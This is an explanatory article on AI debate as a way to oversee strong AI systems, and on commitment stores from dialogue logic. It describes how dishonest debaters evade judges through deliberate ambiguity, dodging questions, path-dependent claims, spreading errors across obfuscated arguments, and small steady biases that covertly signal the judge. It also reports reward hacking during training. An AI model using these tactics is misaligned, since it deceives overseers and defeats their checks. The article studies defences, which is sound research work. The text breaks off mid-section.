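# Commitment stores and the consistency of AI debaters

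## What are AI debate and commitment stores?

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems argue for rival answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*. A commitment store is a public, running list of the statements that one speaker in a dialogue has asserted or accepted and has not taken back. The concept comes from the philosophy of argument, where Charles Hamblin introduced it in 1970. In an AI debate, such a list might help the judge catch a debater that changes its position or contradicts something it has already conceded.

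### The debate game

In the simplest version of the game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "the winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each debater to maximise its chance of winning. Debate is mainly a training method, so once training is over, developers can ask for an answer without running a debate. To save human time, Irving and colleagues also suggest training a model to predict the human judge's verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates.

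AI debate uses a weak judge because for some tasks no stronger one exists. A person can show a system how to label a photograph, and someone who can't do a backflip can still recognise a good one when a robot performs it. On harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to find alone. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the company's public summary of the proposal, gives the example of a system that coordinates a large set of industrial robots. A second system as capable as the first can look for the flaw and point it out, which leaves the person with the easier job of deciding whether it is real. OpenAI compares this to expert witnesses arguing before a jury. It also acknowledges that people might still judge poorly, because of bias or because even the simplest disputed fact is too hard for them.

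In the stock example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange follows a single line of argument to a point the judge can settle, leaving out everything else one might say about beaches or the weather in February. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching her answer to Hawaii, she should lose, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

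Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. Replace the human with a judge H that can run only fast (polynomial-time) procedures. Alice wins the debate on a question q if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

that is, if she has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until H says yes. A judge who merely checks one system's answer can handle the class of problems known as NP. With a debate of polynomial length and perfect play, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe to be far larger.

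For example, Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, she must be wrong about at least one half, and Bob says which. She splits that half again and Bob picks again, until one number is left, which the judge can test for primality. Before that test, the judge only adds and subtracts. The procedure depends on Alice's earlier totals staying fixed. If she could quietly revise them each time Bob picked a half, the search would never find the false one.

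Language models in 2018 could not hold a debate, so the first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. Two debaters, one honest and one lying, saw the digit and took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier that acted as judge. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels. The honest debater won 88.9% of games when the debaters chose the six pixels. Part of that increase comes from the judge choosing between two digits instead of ten.

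The 88.9% figure comes from games in which the liar had to name its digit in advance. When the liar could leave its claim open and win on any wrong guess, the honest debater's share of wins fell to 74.4%. With four pixels, it fell from 85.2% to 59.7%. This is early evidence that holding a liar to a claim helps the honest debater, but it is weak because these debaters made no arguments or concessions, and the uncommitted liar could win with any of nine wrong digits.

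### Hamblin's record of what speakers have said

Hamblin was an Australian logician and early computer scientist. Mackenzie, who attended Hamblin's seminar from 1968, argues in *What Hamblin's Book Fallacies Was About* (2011) that Hamblin used the ostensible subject of his book *Fallacies* (1970), bad arguments, to introduce a broader one. Hamblin wanted to treat questions of logic as questions about what two people may say to each other. He did this with formal dialogue games, which are sets of exact rules stating which moves speakers may make, when, and with what effect.

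Hamblin reasoned that a speaker who has to stay consistent needs a list of past commitments to check each new statement against. He named these lists commitment stores and wrote that "they keep a running tally of a person's commitments", in a passage that appears in *A dialogue model of belief*. A year later he spelled out how a statement becomes a commitment. Under the definition given in *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System* (Walton, 2011), speakers are committed to what they say, to what they agree to when someone else says it, and to whatever clearly follows from either.

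The game Walton describes has five kinds of move. A speaker can assert a statement, retract one, ask whether something is true, ask why it is true, or demand that the other side resolve a conflict between a statement and its negation. Both speakers can see both stores throughout. A judge in an AI debate already has the full transcript, but a store adds an up-to-date record of which statements the speaker is still committed to.

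The store lists public statements, not beliefs. Venant and Asher (2015), in *Dynamics of Public Commitments in Dialogue*, point out that people commit themselves even when nobody believes them. Someone may ask "Did you eat all of my cookies?" already knowing the answer, just to get a reply on record for later use. Prakken, in *Historical Overview of Formal Argumentation*, gives the example of a defendant in a criminal trial, who may know that he is guilty but is still committed to his innocence if he publicly maintains it.

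This choice also has a practical reason. Some designers of software agents once wrote rules of the form "tell another agent something only if you believe it and the other does not". *A dialogue model of belief* notes that a programmer may have no way to determine what an agent believes, and that many researchers moved to public commitments instead. Prakken makes a similar complaint about dialogue rules that refer to private beliefs, since an outside observer can't check whether anyone is following them. The judge of an AI debate is also an outside observer, and so can't check either.

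A contradiction in a commitment store is weak evidence of lying. A lie requires the speaker to think the statement false, but a speaker who contradicts an earlier statement may have forgotten it or changed their mind when new evidence came in. It matters at least as much for oversight that a careful liar can avoid contradictions, so a consistent store doesn't show that the speaker is honest.

Hamblin's successors sorted dialogues by their purpose, and two of their types recur below. In a persuasion dialogue, speakers who disagree try to win each other over. In an inquiry dialogue, speakers pool what they know to find out whether a statement can be proved. AI debate looks more like persuasion, except that the debaters try to win over a judge instead of each other. Neither debater gains anything by being persuaded, so a concession mostly hurts the debater who makes it, whereas in ordinary persuasion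 it is a step towards agreement.

### The bridge debate

Suppose two debaters, A and B, disagree about whether a city can reopen a repaired bridge. Five statements matter:

- R: the bridge can reopen to all traffic.
- P: the bridge passed every load test.
- G: the load tests left out lorries over 30 tonnes.
- L: lorries over 30 tonnes use the bridge.
- C: the load tests covered every vehicle that uses the bridge.

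The bookkeeping below is kept as simple as possible. Asserting or conceding a statement adds it to the speaker's store, retracting it removes it, and asking a question changes nothing. Real rule sets are more complex, and many would also commit A to the link between its reason and its claim.

| Turn | Move | A's store afterwards | B's store afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A asserts R | R | empty |
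| 2 | B asserts not-R and asks why R | R | not-R |
| 3 | A gives P as its reason | R, P | not-R |
| 4 | B asserts G and L | R, P | not-R, G, L |
| 5 | A concedes G and L | R, P, G, L | not-R, G, L |
| 6 | B asks again why R | R, P, G, L | not-R, G, L |
| 7 | A gives C as its reason | R, P, G, L, C | not-R, G, L |

At turn 7 A's store becomes inconsistent, because the concessions G and L together rule out C. C is compatible with G alone, since the tests may have left out heavy lorries because none ever cross. It is also compatible with L alone, since the tests may have included heavy lorries. A judge who compares the new claim with each earlier statement separately will therefore find no contradiction.

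A's store also doesn't contain both a statement and its negation, which is the situation Hamblin's demand for resolution addresses. Someone first has to infer not-C from G and L together. On Hamblin's definition, A was committed to not-C from turn 5 onwards, because it clearly follows from what A had accepted. Rule sets differ on whether the written list should include such consequences and on who has to point them out.

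The contradiction also leaves the original question open. R is compatible with both G and L, since a bridge can be strong enough for lorries even if nobody has tested them on it. A has lost its second reason for R, and perhaps some of the judge's trust.

### Four kinds of change that look alike

Suppose that at turn 7 A had instead said that it no longer accepts G, because a later round of tests used 44-tonne lorries, and had then asserted C. This is an open retraction. It removes G from A's store, and the remaining commitments (R, P, L and C) are consistent. Under the rule Mackenzie describes, someone who has agreed to a set of statements may not deny what follows from them, but may withdraw one of them and so regain the right to deny the consequence. B still holds G and can dispute the new evidence. Some commitments are harder to retract. Walton and Krabbe, in *Commitment in Dialogue*,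 study when an arguer may retract a commitment without breaking a rule and when the arguer must stand by it.

A silent position shift is harder to spot. For example, after turn 5 A might start arguing that the bridge is safe for cars and buses, without withdrawing R or saying anything that conflicts with R, G or L. A consistency check would find no contradiction, even though A has stopped defending its original answer. The store can still help because R remains on A's list, so B can ask A to either defend R or withdraw it.

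The actual turn 7 is a contradiction, meaning a statement that can't be true together with commitments the speaker has not retracted. A contradiction can occur with or without a position shift. Here, A still defends R at turn 7, as it did at turn 1, and has changed only the facts it relies on.

Rewording is another difficulty. If A had said at turn 7 that no lorry heavier than 30 tonnes took part in the load tests, it would have been repeating G. A program that compares sentences letter by letter would list this as a new commitment, which is untidy but harmless. Treating a different claim as a repetition is more serious, because a small change in wording can change the content. If A had claimed that the tests covered every vehicle that *regularly* uses the bridge, there might be no contradiction, provided that heavy lorries cross only occasionally.

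Debaters have an obvious motive to exploit ambiguity, which Venant and Asher call "an essential strategic tool", since a speaker can say something that commits them on one reading and not on another. In one of their examples, a speaker says that a colleague isn't coming to the meeting, and that it has been cancelled. A listener objects that the colleague is staying away because he is ill. The speaker replies that he never denied this, and that he meant the colleague's absence had caused the cancellation. Venant and Asher think the listener was not wrong to take him to mean that the cancellation explained the absence. Their first formal model, in which every utterance leaves both sides with a shared record of who is committed to what, handles such disputes badly, so they built a second. In the bridge debate, A could likewise protest at turn 7 that "every vehicle" had meant only everyday traffic.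 Someone would then have to decide which reading goes into the store, and both debaters have an interest in that decision.

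## How is debate meant to push a dishonest debater into contradiction?

True statements can't contradict one another, so a debater that sticks to the truth can answer a new question without worrying about what it said before. A debater defending a false answer has to invent support for it. Each invention has to fit the earlier ones and any real facts the opponent brings up, and the opponent chooses which claims to question. The argument is that the dishonest debater must eventually either deny something the judge can check or contradict itself.

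Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", though they say only experiments can show whether it holds in a given setting. They illustrate it with a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog. The judge can't see the photograph, but each debater may reveal one pixel. Alice says, truthfully, that the picture shows a cat and that the centre of a small rectangle is its green eye. Bob has claimed it shows a dog, so he can't admit that the green spot is a cat's eye and says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of a thin rectangle around the spot. Bob now has to make up another detail, and the dispute narrows to a single pixel, which Alice reveals. Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie when the players knew the game,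 but they left a formal test for later.

### Commitments in a mathematical model

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, give commitments a more explicit role. In their version of the animal dispute, a debater can lose by making a claim that conflicts with its answer or with commitments from its earlier arguments, or by making one specific enough for the judge to test. They expect consistency to favour the debater who describes the world accurately, and write that commitments and high-level claims "seem critical for the success of debate".

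Kovařík and Carey say such a debate would need effect rules, like those Prakken describes, that specify how each new argument changes the debaters' commitments. It would also need a model of how commitments bear on one another, because without one nobody can tell when two of them conflict. They suggest a Bayesian network, which is a map of variables linked by probabilities. Each argument would then be a claim about the value of one variable. They warn that such networks are hard to obtain and take a lot of computation to use.

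Feature debate, the model Kovařík and Carey analyse, has no commitments of this kind. It represents the world as a long list of numbered features, and each argument reveals the true value of one feature. They leave out lies, arguing that a lie gains nothing if the opponent can point it out and the judge can test and penalise it. But without false statements the model has no contradictions, so its theorems don't test their view that commitments are critical.

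The theorems show that a debate can fail completely even when both sides stay consistent. Suppose the right answer to a question is "yes" only if eleven separate facts all hold. All eleven do hold, but each debater has only ten turns. The honest debater reveals ten facts and runs out of turns, while the opponent spends its turns on irrelevant truths. If the judge thought the eleventh fact very unlikely to begin with, the judge will answer "no". The commitment stores for this debate would contain only true statements, and therefore no contradictions.

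### What dishonest debaters did in practice

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates that a team at OpenAI ran between people in the second half of 2019. Two people who understood a physics problem stood in for the AI systems. One argued honestly for the right answer and the other argued for a clearly worse one. The judge didn't know the subject. A typical question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes of reading.

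In the early debates, the two sides took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. These debates didn't work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each problem. The dishonest debaters rarely had to contradict themselves because they could avoid saying anything definite. They ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or complained that they were too vague. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant, then changed the subject with a question of its own. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections a debater had answered.

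A commitment store would have helped only slightly here. The judge could have seen from it how little the dishonest debater had committed to, but a debater that asserts nothing can't be caught in a contradiction. A list of unanswered questions might have helped more.

The team therefore looked for ways to hold the debaters to definite positions. It considered several formal styles of argument and precommitment, in which debaters state their position on certain claims in advance. It also tried recursion, in which the debaters break an argument into smaller claims, pick one, and debate only that one in the next round. The judge then decides the whole debate on the last and narrowest dispute.

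The rules that came out of this work include something close to what Hamblin meant by a concession. Each debater states two to four claims and may object to the other's claims. A debater who receives an objection either challenges it or concedes it, and a conceded objection becomes part of that debater's own argument. Debaters can also label text with a number and refer back to it, and the judge can trust that the number points to the original words.

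All these stricter formats ran into ambiguity. Barnes and colleagues explain the problem with a dishonest debater who argues for a false conclusion Y in two steps:

1. X is true.
2. If X is true, then Y is true.

X has two reasonable meanings. X1 is true but doesn't support Y, while X2 supports Y but is false. If the honest debater disputes X, the dishonest debater says it meant X1. If the honest debater disputes that X supports Y, the dishonest debater says it meant X2. Each defence sounds fine, and the judge never hears both because the debate follows only one line of attack.

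In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble in it, floating in a tub, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the tub doesn't necessarily overflow, because the ice is taking up room that the air used to occupy. If "the iceberg" includes the air, an increase in displacement would make the tub overflow, but its displacement doesn't increase.

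When a phrase has only two possible meanings, the honest debater can ask which one the other side intends. But "the displacement due to the iceberg" turned out to have many, depending on whether it counted the air, whether it referred to volume or weight, and whether it covered displaced air as well as displaced water. The judge couldn't simply rule against whoever spoke ambiguously, because the debaters had 250 characters for a whole argument and the honest one would be ambiguous too.

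A commitment store doesn't remove this difficulty, because it would list X and "if X, then Y", which are consistent as written. The inconsistency appears only when someone fixes the meaning of X, and the dishonest debater puts that off until it knows which step its opponent is attacking.

### Cross-examination

The team's answer was to question the debater as it was before it knew where the attack would fall. In the 2019 rules, cross-examination works as follows:

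1. A debater picks something the opponent said earlier and writes a question about it, of up to 200 characters.
2. The system makes a copy of the opponent as it was just after making that statement. The copy knows nothing of the later debate and can't communicate with other copies.
3. The copy answers, also in up to 200 characters.
4. The questioner may repeat this a moderate number of times, perhaps ten, and may show the judge any of the answers as part of its argument.

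The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge doesn't have to read it all.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask copies of the dishonest debater whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. If the copies usually answer "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If they usually answer "ice and air", it attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking. If their answers vary, it shows the judge two that conflict. The dishonest debater can either settle the details of its argument early, which exposes the flaw, or leave them open and risk being caught giving inconsistent answers.

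A debater can still evade questions, but its opponent can now use the evasion against it. Suppose a copy of the debater won't say whether some claim C is true and complains that the question is badly framed. If the debater later relies on C, the opponent can show the judge the earlier refusal. Barnes and colleagues hope this is enough, though they think a debater may still get around the rules with some mixture of evasion and inconsistency.

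They also give an example with prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. Pressed on this, it claims five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The next round splits that range at 5, and the debater claims two primes "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the claim is true, but the debater has counted 5 twice, once in each part of the range. If it excludes 5, the parts don't overlap, but the claim is false because 7 is the only prime left. The honest debater asks for a definition using the signs for "less than", "greater than" and "equal to". The dishonest debater chooses the definition that excludes 5, which leaves the judge a single false claim to check.

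Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team needed a substitute. If a cross-examination answer surprised the opponent, the opponent could return to the earlier point in the debate, have the answer confirmed, and replay from there. This depends on good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back forever. Another idea, which the team hadn't tested, was to have debaters work in pairs. One partner would leave the room and later answer the same question knowing only the earlier part of the debate. Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination seems to help in practice, but they support this with worked examples rather than a comparison of judges' accuracy with and without it.

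### What a weak judge can check

The theoretical case for cross-examination is stronger. Barnes and colleagues show that it extends what a fast judge can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which computer scientists believe is a larger class. NEXP contains problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponentially long to check.

Debate is meant to push a dishonest debater into contradiction by getting it to commit to a document that nobody could read in full. Suppose a computation has an enormous number of steps, and even one intermediate state is too long for the judge to read. A dishonest debater claims a false final result and gives only a vague summary of the state halfway through. It can then interpret the summary as following from the start if the opponent attacks the first half, or as leading to the false result if the opponent attacks the second.

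Under cross-examination, the honest debater can ask copies of the dishonest debater from the start of the debate for any single digit of the halfway state. These copies don't know which half is under attack. If they usually give the same answer for each digit, the dishonest debater is in effect committed to one exact state, and one of the two halves must contain an error. The honest debater picks that half and repeats the procedure until the dispute is about one step, which involves only a few digits. The dishonest debater must then either defend a step that is plainly wrong or change a digit. If it changes a digit, asking the early copies for that digit a few times will very probably produce an answer that contradicts it.

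This proof gives both debaters unlimited computing power and assumes that the honest one knows everything the dishonest one does. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, drop the first assumption for the honest debater. They look for debates that an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. They define cross-examination as the ability to question independent copies of the debaters that can't communicate with each other. Developers can easily do this with language models by running several copies of a model, or by removing the earlier messages of the debate from its input and asking again. The paper also lets the judge read selected parts of the transcript instead of all of it.

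The table gives the resource bounds that Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove. T is the number of steps in the computation under dispute, S is the memory it uses, and l is the length of one question to a human. O(…) means that resource use grows no faster than the expression in brackets, apart from a constant factor.

| Type of debate | Honest debater's work | Judge's work | Questions to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
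| No cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
| With cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
| With cross-examination, human answers vary | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) |

Cross-examination leaves the honest debater's work unchanged but removes S from the judge's work, so the judge no longer has to do more work when a computation uses a lot of memory. In the procedure behind the second row, debater A writes out every step of the computation, debater B names one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks that step against the earlier entries it depends on.

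In this setting, it can be proved that lies lead to contradiction. A has to write down every step, and fixed rules determine what follows from what, so if the result is false, at least one step doesn't follow. Few real debates have these constraints. In the bridge debate, for instance, no rule determines which facts A must state or how they lead to reopening the bridge.

The third row covers questions that people answer differently. K measures how strongly the final result depends on small changes in those answers, and the protocol is efficient only when K is small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a review of studies on caffeine and learning as an example. Debater A leaves out a study and estimates a 75% chance that a human would find a clear flaw in the study's methods. If B objects, human raters answer the question, and A wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. The guarantee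 is also weaker here, since an honest A wins at least three times in five when the claim is true, and a dishonest A wins at most two times in five when it is false. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens that gap.

These checks test one step at a time, so they can miss a small bias repeated over many steps. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a debater that wins honestly on the main question but shifts each probability slightly in the same direction to convey something else to the judge. For example, a debater arguing that a structure is unsafe might choose its evidence to hint that poor maintenance was to blame. Each shift is too small for the opponent to win a challenge over it.

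Their remedy lets the opponent challenge the average gap between the debater's reports and human judgement over a window of recent rounds. The judge upholds the challenge if that gap is at least 1/(4d√N), where N is the number of rounds in the window and d is 150K rounded up. The threshold for a single report is 1/(4d), so a window of 100 rounds can catch a steady bias one tenth as large. Holland and colleagues prove that, on a true claim, an unbiased debater still wins at least 60% of the time, while one with a steady bias above a set size wins at most one debate in 150. The remedy also requires more work from the judge.

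Even with K equal to 1, Holland and colleagues' guarantee that the biased debater does about as well as an honest one covers only bias shifts of up to about 0.04 percentage points. By their formula, a shift that small would take millions of rounds to convey much. A bias that kept changing direction would also cancel out in the average. The proposal is still relevant to commitment stores because it uses a record of a debater's statements to find a pattern that no single statement reveals. But it compares that record with human judgement, whereas a consistency check compares the statements with each other.

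### Consistent lies and honest inconsistencies

A false story can be consistent. Barnes and colleagues noticed that dishonest debaters often broke a problem down incorrectly, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. Cross-examining them about each claim would produce the same true answers every time. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both seemed honest, but rejected the idea because the two could then agree on statements that sound consistent but are false. Debaters therefore need an incentive to expose each other's lies, and a judge who looked only for contradictions would lose much of the benefit of that incentive.

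Honest debaters can also be inconsistent. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies of an honest model may answer the same question differently. The 2019 rules make this worse by letting the questioner pick which answers to show. If an honest model gives its usual answer 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten answers will differ. Barnes and colleagues tell judges to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, and that a debater caught lying or misleading should lose. A judge who mistook a chance difference for a lie could therefore decide the whole debate on it. Showing the judge how often each answer came up would be fairer, and would still expose a debater whose copies are evenly split.

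Readers raised related problems in the comments on Barnes and colleagues' post. One suggested rule was that a team loses as soon as two partners answer a yes-or-no question differently. An opponent could exploit that rule by asking something so obscure that two honest people would probably disagree. Partners could also beat it by answering "yes" to everything, which is consistent but gives the judge no information. One reader proposed reversing the question at random, so that one partner is asked whether the animal is a dog and the other whether it is *not* a dog. If answers are freely worded, someone also has to decide whether "dog" and "canine" count as the same answer.

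Barnes and colleagues point out that cross-examination rewards a debater for being unpredictable to its opponent while still agreeing with its own copies. These aims conflict when the opponent is a copy of the same model. They suspect that the game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change, so training might never converge.

### Flaws that neither side can find

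An obfuscated argument is a long argument with a flaw that neither debater can locate. The honest debater may be sure the conclusion is false but not know which step to attack.

Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem in a debate about whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. Beth Barnes played both sides. She was confident that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, to argue for the wrong answer. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but couldn't say where. She could still have appealed to the impossibility of perpetual motion, but the judge would then have had to weigh one large argument against another, which debate is supposed to avoid.

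In a counting problem, a liar can hide an error by spreading it evenly across the range. In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knew which half of the range contained Alice's mistake. Suppose instead that both debaters know the correct total, but the range is too large to count exactly, so they have to estimate the count in each half. Alice overstates the total by eight and puts about four of the excess in each half. Bob can't tell which half is worse, so he picks one at random. Alice then spreads the remaining four over its two halves, and so on. After three rounds, her figure for the part under discussion is off by about one. After several more, it probably contains no error. By the time the range is small enough to count, Alice's figure for it is likely to be right, and she wins.

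Alice never contradicts herself in this example, because her figures for the halves always add up to her figure for the whole. Her commitment store would pass any consistency check. Cross-examination doesn't help either, because her copies can all give the same figures.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by covering only arguments short enough for the honest debater to work through in full. They leave open whether any protocol can handle longer ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety research, also lists obfuscated arguments as unsolved. Later in 2025, Brown-Cohen and others proposed prover-estimator debate, in which one side breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. According to Holland and colleagues, an honest debater can then win with about as much computing power as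 a dishonest one, provided the argument is stable. An argument is stable, roughly, if small errors about the parts don't change the conclusion much.

A proof that honesty is the best strategy doesn't guarantee that training will find it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents on prover-estimator games, and the agents exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into play that conveyed no information. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports more encouraging results from training models on mathematics problems with another model as judge. When a single model was trained on the judge's scores, those scores kept rising while its accuracy peaked early and then fell. Training with debate reduced this problem. That result supports debate as a whole, but it doesn't show that the risk of being caught in a contradiction kept the debaters accurate.

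### Recorded statements and unspoken ones

Cross-examination targets what Google DeepMind calls path-dependent lying. A dishonest debater may be ready to call a statement true if the debate goes one way and false if it goes another. Only one of those debates takes place, so only one of the two claims reaches the transcript. A commitment store records what the debater said, so it can't show a contradiction with what the debater would have said. Google DeepMind describes a remedy in which the opponent can at any point erase the debater's memory of the current debate, ask whether the statement is true or false, and carry the answer back into the main debate. The rules then penalise the debater for contradicting that answer.

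At turn 3 of the bridge debate, A supports reopening the bridge by saying that it passed every load test. This could mean every test that engineers ran, which is true but is little evidence that the bridge can carry heavy lorries. It could also mean every test the bridge needs for the traffic it will carry, which would support reopening but is false. A's store contains the same sentence either way. To find out which meaning A intends, B can ask a copy of A from just after turn 3 whether the tests included lorries over 30 tonnes. If the copy says yes, the judge can check that against the test records. If it says no, A's reason doesn't support reopening the bridge to all traffic.

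A store is better suited to turn 7, where A's new claim conflicts with its two earlier concessions. B can show the conflict without a copy of A, but the judge needs to have both concessions in view, which is harder in a long debate. Irving and colleagues worry that a judge may be able to follow only a few statements at a time. Such a judge could easily miss a conflict with a concession made fifty turns earlier, and a store would keep that concession visible.

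The two methods could work together if each cross-examination answer went into the debater's store. Someone would then have to decide which answers count. Suppose B questions ten copies of A, and eight say that the tests included heavy lorries while two say they did not. If B may choose which answer to record, it can hold A to something A rarely says. If the rules record only the majority answer, the store will omit the disagreement, which may be the best evidence that A hasn't settled on a meaning.

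## How do persuasion dialogues add, remove and test commitments?

Designers of dialogue games have to decide what each kind of move adds to a speaker's store. They disagree about whether silence counts as assent, when a speaker may take back a commitment, and who has to point out a contradiction. These choices determine which contradictions a store can expose.

### The parts of a persuasion system

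Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, compares the main systems by breaking each one into the same parts:

- The topic language contains the statements that speakers can argue about. In the bridge debate these would be R, P, G, L, C and their negations.
- The communication language contains the moves, such as claiming a statement or asking why it is true.
- The protocol determines which moves are legal at each point.
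- The effect rules determine how each move changes the commitment stores.
- The outcome rules determine who wins.

A system also needs a logic for working out what follows from what. Some systems add a set of facts that nobody may dispute, such as the relevant laws in a court case.

The bridge debate followed the core effect rules that most systems share. In the table, φ stands for any statement, S for a set of reasons, and C for the speaker's store just before the move.

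| Move | Speaker's store after the move |
|---|---|
| claim φ | C ∪ {φ} (φ goes in) |
| concede φ | C ∪ {φ} (φ goes in) |
| retract φ | C − {φ} (φ comes out) |
| why φ? | C (no change) |
| φ since S | C plus at least the statements in S |

The new store depends only on the old store and the latest move, so a judge or a program can update it without rereading the debate. Prakken's later chapter, *Models of Persuasion Dialogue*, describes these rules as generally accepted. The last row includes the words "at least" because some systems also commit the speaker to φ itself, and others to the link "if S, then φ".

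The outcome rules matter for AI debate because many of these games have no judge. In what Prakken calls pure persuasion, the commitment stores determine the outcome. The claim's defender wins if the opponent accepts it and loses by retracting it. In conflict resolution, a third party can decide differently, as when a court convicts a suspect who has maintained his innocence. AI debate is conflict resolution in this sense. Walton's *Commitment, Types of Dialogue & Fallacies* (1993) draws a similar line between a critical discussion, which aims to resolve a disagreement by reasoned argument, and a debate, in which each side tries to persuade an audience or referee. The games below offer AI debate a way to keep commitment stores, but most leave out the judge's verdict.

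### A medieval game of consistency

The obligatio, which logicians developed in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, is one of the oldest dialogue games and exists only to test consistency. An opponent tries to drive a respondent into contradiction. Hamblin drew on the game for his work, and Uckelman's *Medieval Disputationes de obligationibus as Formal Dialogue Systems* (2012) restates it using Prakken's list of the parts of a dialogue system.

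The opponent starts with a statement called the positum. If the respondent agrees to play, the opponent puts forward more statements, and the respondent grants, denies or doubts each one. To doubt a statement is only to remain undecided about it. Walter Burley, who wrote a treatise on the game around 1302, gave the respondent rules that amount to the following:

1. Grant the positum whenever the opponent repeats it.
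2. Grant whatever follows from the positum, the statements already granted and the opposites of those correctly denied.
3. Deny whatever is incompatible with them.
4. Answer anything else truthfully, and doubt it if you don't know.

The game ends when the opponent calls "Cedat tempus" ("Time's up"). What counts then is whether the respondent kept to the rules.

Suppose the respondent is in Oxford and is not a bishop, and the positum is "You are in Rome". The opponent next says, "Either you are not in Rome or you are a bishop." This neither follows from the positum nor conflicts with it, so the respondent has to answer truthfully. He grants it, because he isn't in Rome. The opponent then says, "You are a bishop." That follows from what he has granted, so he must grant it too. He has made no mistakes and his record is consistent, but he has granted two falsehoods. Uckelman shows that an opponent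 can use this pattern to make the respondent grant any statement compatible with a false positum.

The medieval authors also dealt with wording. In Burley's account, a respondent who has granted that Marcus is running need not grant that Tully is running unless the players have established that Marcus and Tully are the same man. Some authors also let the respondent reply by drawing a distinction to clear up an ambiguity. That would have helped in OpenAI's iceberg debate, where the argument depended on what "the iceberg" included.

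Nobody has found a record of an actual obligatio, and historians still disagree about what the game was for. The game is an incomplete model for AI debate because the respondent can't take back an answer.

### Hamblin's free retraction

Hamblin's own game, the Why-Because system with questions, allows players to retract commitments. A player asked "Why A?" must assert A again, give up commitment to A, or state some B together with "if B, then A". A player who gives a reason therefore also becomes committed to the conditional linking it to A. As Walton describes the game, each move changes only the store of the player who makes it.

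Hamblin considered two further rules but required neither. The first allowed a player to ask "Why A?" only if A was in the other player's store and not in the asker's own. The second allowed players to give as reasons only statements that both sides already accepted, which Hamblin thought stricter than necessary. In AI debate, the second rule would be very damaging because a debater could block any argument by refusing to accept its premises.

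A player who holds both A and not-A may face a resolution demand, "Resolve A", and must then withdraw one of them. *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (Krabbe, 1999) illustrates this with a man who is asked whether he ever answers questions and replies that he never does. The questioner gets him to agree that this was his answer, and therefore that he has answered a question. The man then changes his answer to "sometimes". Giving the first reply already contradicted it, but the questioner needed two more questions to make the conflict explicit.

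Krabbe's main complaint is that players in Hamblin's game can retract commitments indefinitely. In another of his examples, one speaker agrees that a man is trustworthy. The other concludes that they should accept the man's statement, and the first replies that perhaps the man isn't trustworthy after all. A commitment store would record all of this correctly, but nobody can build an argument on a concession that the other speaker may retract as soon as it becomes useful.

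Banning retraction would be no better. A successful discussion ends with someone giving up either a claim or a doubt, and a person who never gives way to a strong argument isn't being reasonable. Krabbe's solution is to let speakers retract most things but penalize them for doing so.

### Mackenzie's DC

*Question-begging in non-cumulative systems* (Mackenzie, 1979) sets out a game called DC, in which silence counts as assent. According to Prakken, a claim enters both the speaker's and the hearer's stores, and the hearer can remove it from their own store only by challenging it. When a player supports a claim with a reason, the link from the reason to the claim also enters both stores.

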